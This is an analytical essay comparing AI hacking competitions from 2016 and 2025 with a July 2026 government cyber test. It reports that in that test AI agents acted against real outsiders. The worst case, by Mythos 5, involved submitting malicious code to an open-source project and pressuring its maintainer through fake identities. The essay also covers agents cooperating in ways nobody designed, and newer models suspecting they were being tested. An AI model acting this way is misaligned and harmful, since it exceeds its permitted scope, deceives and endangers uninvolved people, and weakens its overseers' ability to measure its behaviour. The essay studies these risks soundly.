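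The organisers launched every exploit themselves, so the machines never had to determine whether a target was legitimate. Each machine's six opponents had all agreed to be attacked. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so caution had no benefit. On a live network, a failed exploit can crash a service that people depend on.

The referee also caught mistakes. When Mayhem fell behind, the interface rejected its late submissions, and this hurt only its own score. A live network has no such interface, so an attack that arrives an hour late runs against whatever is at that address by then, which may be a different program or someone else's computer.

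The 2025 systems did not attack anyone, and they had help that an attacker would lack: the source code, instructions for building it, and test programs for feeding inputs to it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers left five challenges unscored because those challenges had no such test programs. An attacker often has to find out what software the target is running before looking for a flaw in it.

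In 2025, a proof of vulnerability only had to trigger a fault. Turning a fault into an exploit can take much more work, as Mechanical Phish's record in 2016 showed, so the number of flaws the 2025 systems found is a poor guide to how well they could have attacked.

No system in either final harmed an outsider, but that record is also a poor guide to how AI agents would behave on live networks. The organisers' restrictions left them no means of doing so, so the record isn't evidence that the systems would hold back if they could cause harm.

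### Mayhem against human teams

The nearest thing to a test of whether the results would transfer began the day after the 2016 final, when Mayhem joined 14 human teams in DEF CON's own capture-the-flag contest. The plan to pit a machine against humans was a year old. In *CTF is Dead, Long Live CTF*, Fuzyll called it a watershed but doubted that it would be good for competition among humans.

In DARPA's announcement of the winners, Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that any result except last place "would be shocking" for a machine playing against humans. The human players were experts at a kind of game they knew well, and Walker thought automation might have an advantage only in the first few minutes of a game scheduled to last about 48 hours.

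The contest's organisers, LegitBS, changed its format to accommodate the machine. Teams in such contests normally get a privileged account on their own server, which lets them replace programs and stop misbehaving processes. According to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, teams that year didn't control a server. They submitted their work through the programming interface the machines had used in the Cyber Grand Challenge, with a more convenient interface for people built on top of it.

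Tyler, the engineer who noticed Mayhem's silent rounds, confirms on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the two contests ran on the same platform. Tyler worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge for two years and went straight from its final to captaining a human team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning.

That team won. The scores published by LegitBS (2016) put Mayhem last.

| Place | Team | Points |
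|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaid Parliament of Pwning | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 14 | Samurai | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished less than 2% behind the team above it and about 11% behind seventh place. LegitBS say it was ahead of human teams many times during the game. The winners scored 58% more than Mayhem. In the all-machine final, first place had beaten last by only 14%.

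These totals don't show what went wrong or how much of Mayhem's score came from exploits. Mayhem may have found fewer flaws than the human teams, patched at the wrong times or broken down again, as it had the day before. If the human contest, like the 2016 final, rewarded teams for simply keeping programs running, teams near the bottom could have had similar scores without having similar skill.

The winners' advantage is also hard to interpret because their captain knew the platform unusually well. Mayhem faced better opponents at DEF CON, but the setting was just as controlled, with a referee, a fixed set of programs and opponents who had agreed to play. The result is evidence of how a machine performs against skilled people, but not of how it would behave on a live network.

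### What happened when the 2025 systems left the competition?

All seven teams published their systems' code, but few outsiders could run it. In *OSS-CRS* (2026), Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code more than six months after the final and found that every system depended on cloud services the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis also needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four teams had released a smaller version or a guide for running their system on one computer, but Atlantis's team had not.

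OSS-CRS is a framework meant to solve this problem. It gives each system a fixed share of processors, memory and language-model spending, and passes crashing inputs and patches between systems through shared folders. Chin and colleagues moved the three bug-finders from Atlantis into it, and each took one person between one and about four days. Most of the group were at Georgia Tech, the home of Team Atlanta.

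They then ran the bug-finders on eight ordinary open-source projects, with 3,000 to almost two million lines of code each. Each run had 16 processor cores, up to 24 hours and $50 for language models. The systems found ten bugs that nobody had reported, three of them serious. When the paper appeared in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one, and had not replied about the other six.

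The sample is small, and people with a stake in the system chose and reported it, but it shows that Atlantis's methods work on code that no organiser had prepared. Atlantis got these results using half the capacity of a single machine, a small fraction of what it had used in the final.

Assumptions about installed tools and file locations that had held in the competition often broke after the move to other projects. PDFBox and libavif had caused similar problems in the final. Chin and colleagues had people on hand to fix these problems as they came up, but the 2025 finalists did not.

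Atlantis wrote and tested the patches automatically, but the researchers read every one before sending it to the maintainers. The maintainers' replies therefore can't show how they would have responded to patches from an unsupervised system. In the laboratory, more than a third of the patches that had passed such tests were wrong.

Maintainers had reason to be wary of bug reports from AI tools. Chin and colleagues recount that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, criticised Google for reporting real bugs without patches. Both complaints were about AI tools from outside the competition, but they show that people must spend time checking machine-generated reports, which the competition measured only through its accuracy penalty.

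Even in these deployments, the systems worked on copies of the code. Nobody has used the deployments to test how a 2025 system would behave with access to other people's computers.

### What happened in the July 2026 test?

AISI measured how well models could attack a simulated network. Each agent had to reach a protected piece of data and could choose how to do it. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

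AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

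Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about one in five.

The 2025 agents could choose which files to read and how to repair a flaw, but people had designed the steps around them and the organisers accepted only four kinds of submission. The July agents had a goal, general tools and a connection to the outside world. Like the extra shadowsocks repairs of 2025, approaching a stranger was an unlisted step, but it affected someone outside the exercise.

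Most of the competition systems failed by doing too little, as Mayhem did when it went silent, but Mythos 5 did too much, looking for other routes when the permitted ones were blocked. Its worst run continued until it reached the limit on how much text the model could process, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In the July test, several agents that AISI ran separately on the same task also interacted in a way nobody had designed. One posted public messages offering to work with the others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In 2016, by contrast, the machines could affect one another only through the referee.

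### Could AISI have foreseen it?

In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this error. Testers would have caught the error if they had checked that the task was solvable. But AISI points out that agents also went outside the exercise in some runs with correct instructions.

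AISI knew that agents look for routes their operators didn't intend. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that a model trained to behave well needed that instruction. The general danger was therefore foreseeable, but AISI writes that the severity was greater than it had expected.

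In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer information would have stopped the model. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

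With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly about the attack, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. A designer who relied on these answers would have wrongly predicted what the model would do.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 obeyed in 22 of 25 samples and attacked in the other three. With so few samples, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that operators would usually put such an order in the main instructions, where it might work better. Still, an instruction to a language model only makes an action less likely, whereas Mechanical Phish, a 2016 machine, couldn't take a kind of action if its designers had left out the code for it.

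Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
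| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are at opposite ends of this range, so results for one version of a model may not predict results for the next. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its recorded reasoning suggests this was mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might go further where those obstacles were smaller.

The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate it from the models' awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly concluded that its tool results were invented, and it might act differently if it believed them.

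Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases besides the one in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises run by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 records. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. A wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe. This suggests such incidents are very rare across all of Anthropic's testing, but most of those records probably come from settings where an agent could not have reached an outsider. AISI's figure of one run in five is a better guide for hard hacking tasks with an open connection.

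### Ordinary faults or a warning?

The competitions can support two opposite views of autonomous cyber weapons. One is that the systems failed because of ordinary engineering faults, which a military or company could remove by testing its software properly. The other is that the failures are a reason not to let machines act without supervision at a speed people can't match.

The evidence from the finals strongly supports the engineering view. Full disks, exhausted memory and wrong settings are familiar problems, and OSS-CRS already includes remedies for some of them. It caps each system's memory so that one can't use up what the others need, and it keeps the others running if one crashes. AISI's response to the July incident is also largely engineering: tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

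But much of this discipline depends on conditions that a live attack lacks. AISI can make its exercises safer by cutting off the internet, but an agent attacking a real network needs the connection to do its job. Its operator also can't rehearse on the real target and may not know what software the target runs. Even the 2025 teams, who could rehearse, encountered projects that didn't fit their assumptions.

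Rehearsal also works less well against rare choices than against steady faults. A backlog like Mayhem's would have appeared in almost any full-length practice run under a realistic load. If an agent takes a harmful step in a share p of its runs, the chance that n practice runs will all look clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% per run, a hundred practice runs would show nothing wrong about 74% of the time. It would take roughly 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in practice as in use, which may not be true because the newer models are suspicious of tests.

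The finals give less support to the warning about speed than to the warning about supervision. In 2016 the referee allowed only one set of moves every five minutes or more, so no exchange could escalate faster than that. The worst failures in both finals lasted long enough that a person could have stepped in if the rules had allowed it.

The 2026 incidents fit the same pattern. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's test continued from 25 to 28 July, until general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the network. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. In both cases people would have had time to act, but nobody was watching for such incidents.

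Speed can still be dangerous. Mythos 5's worst attempt failed because the project accepted changes only after a person had looked at them, which forced the agent to work at human pace. Software that runs unattended has no such check, and an agent that moved on from each computer it captured could do a lot of damage in AISI's hour. Neither final tested this kind of attack, so they aren't evidence of runaway conflict between machines.

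DARPA's Walker was more hopeful, saying in 2016 that automation might someday cancel the attacker's natural advantage and give defenders "a chance at a fair fight". The 2025 systems are progress towards that because they repair flaws in software that people use. But a repair doesn't protect anyone until a maintainer accepts it, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it in the meantime. Six of the ten reports from OSS-CRS were still waiting for an answer.
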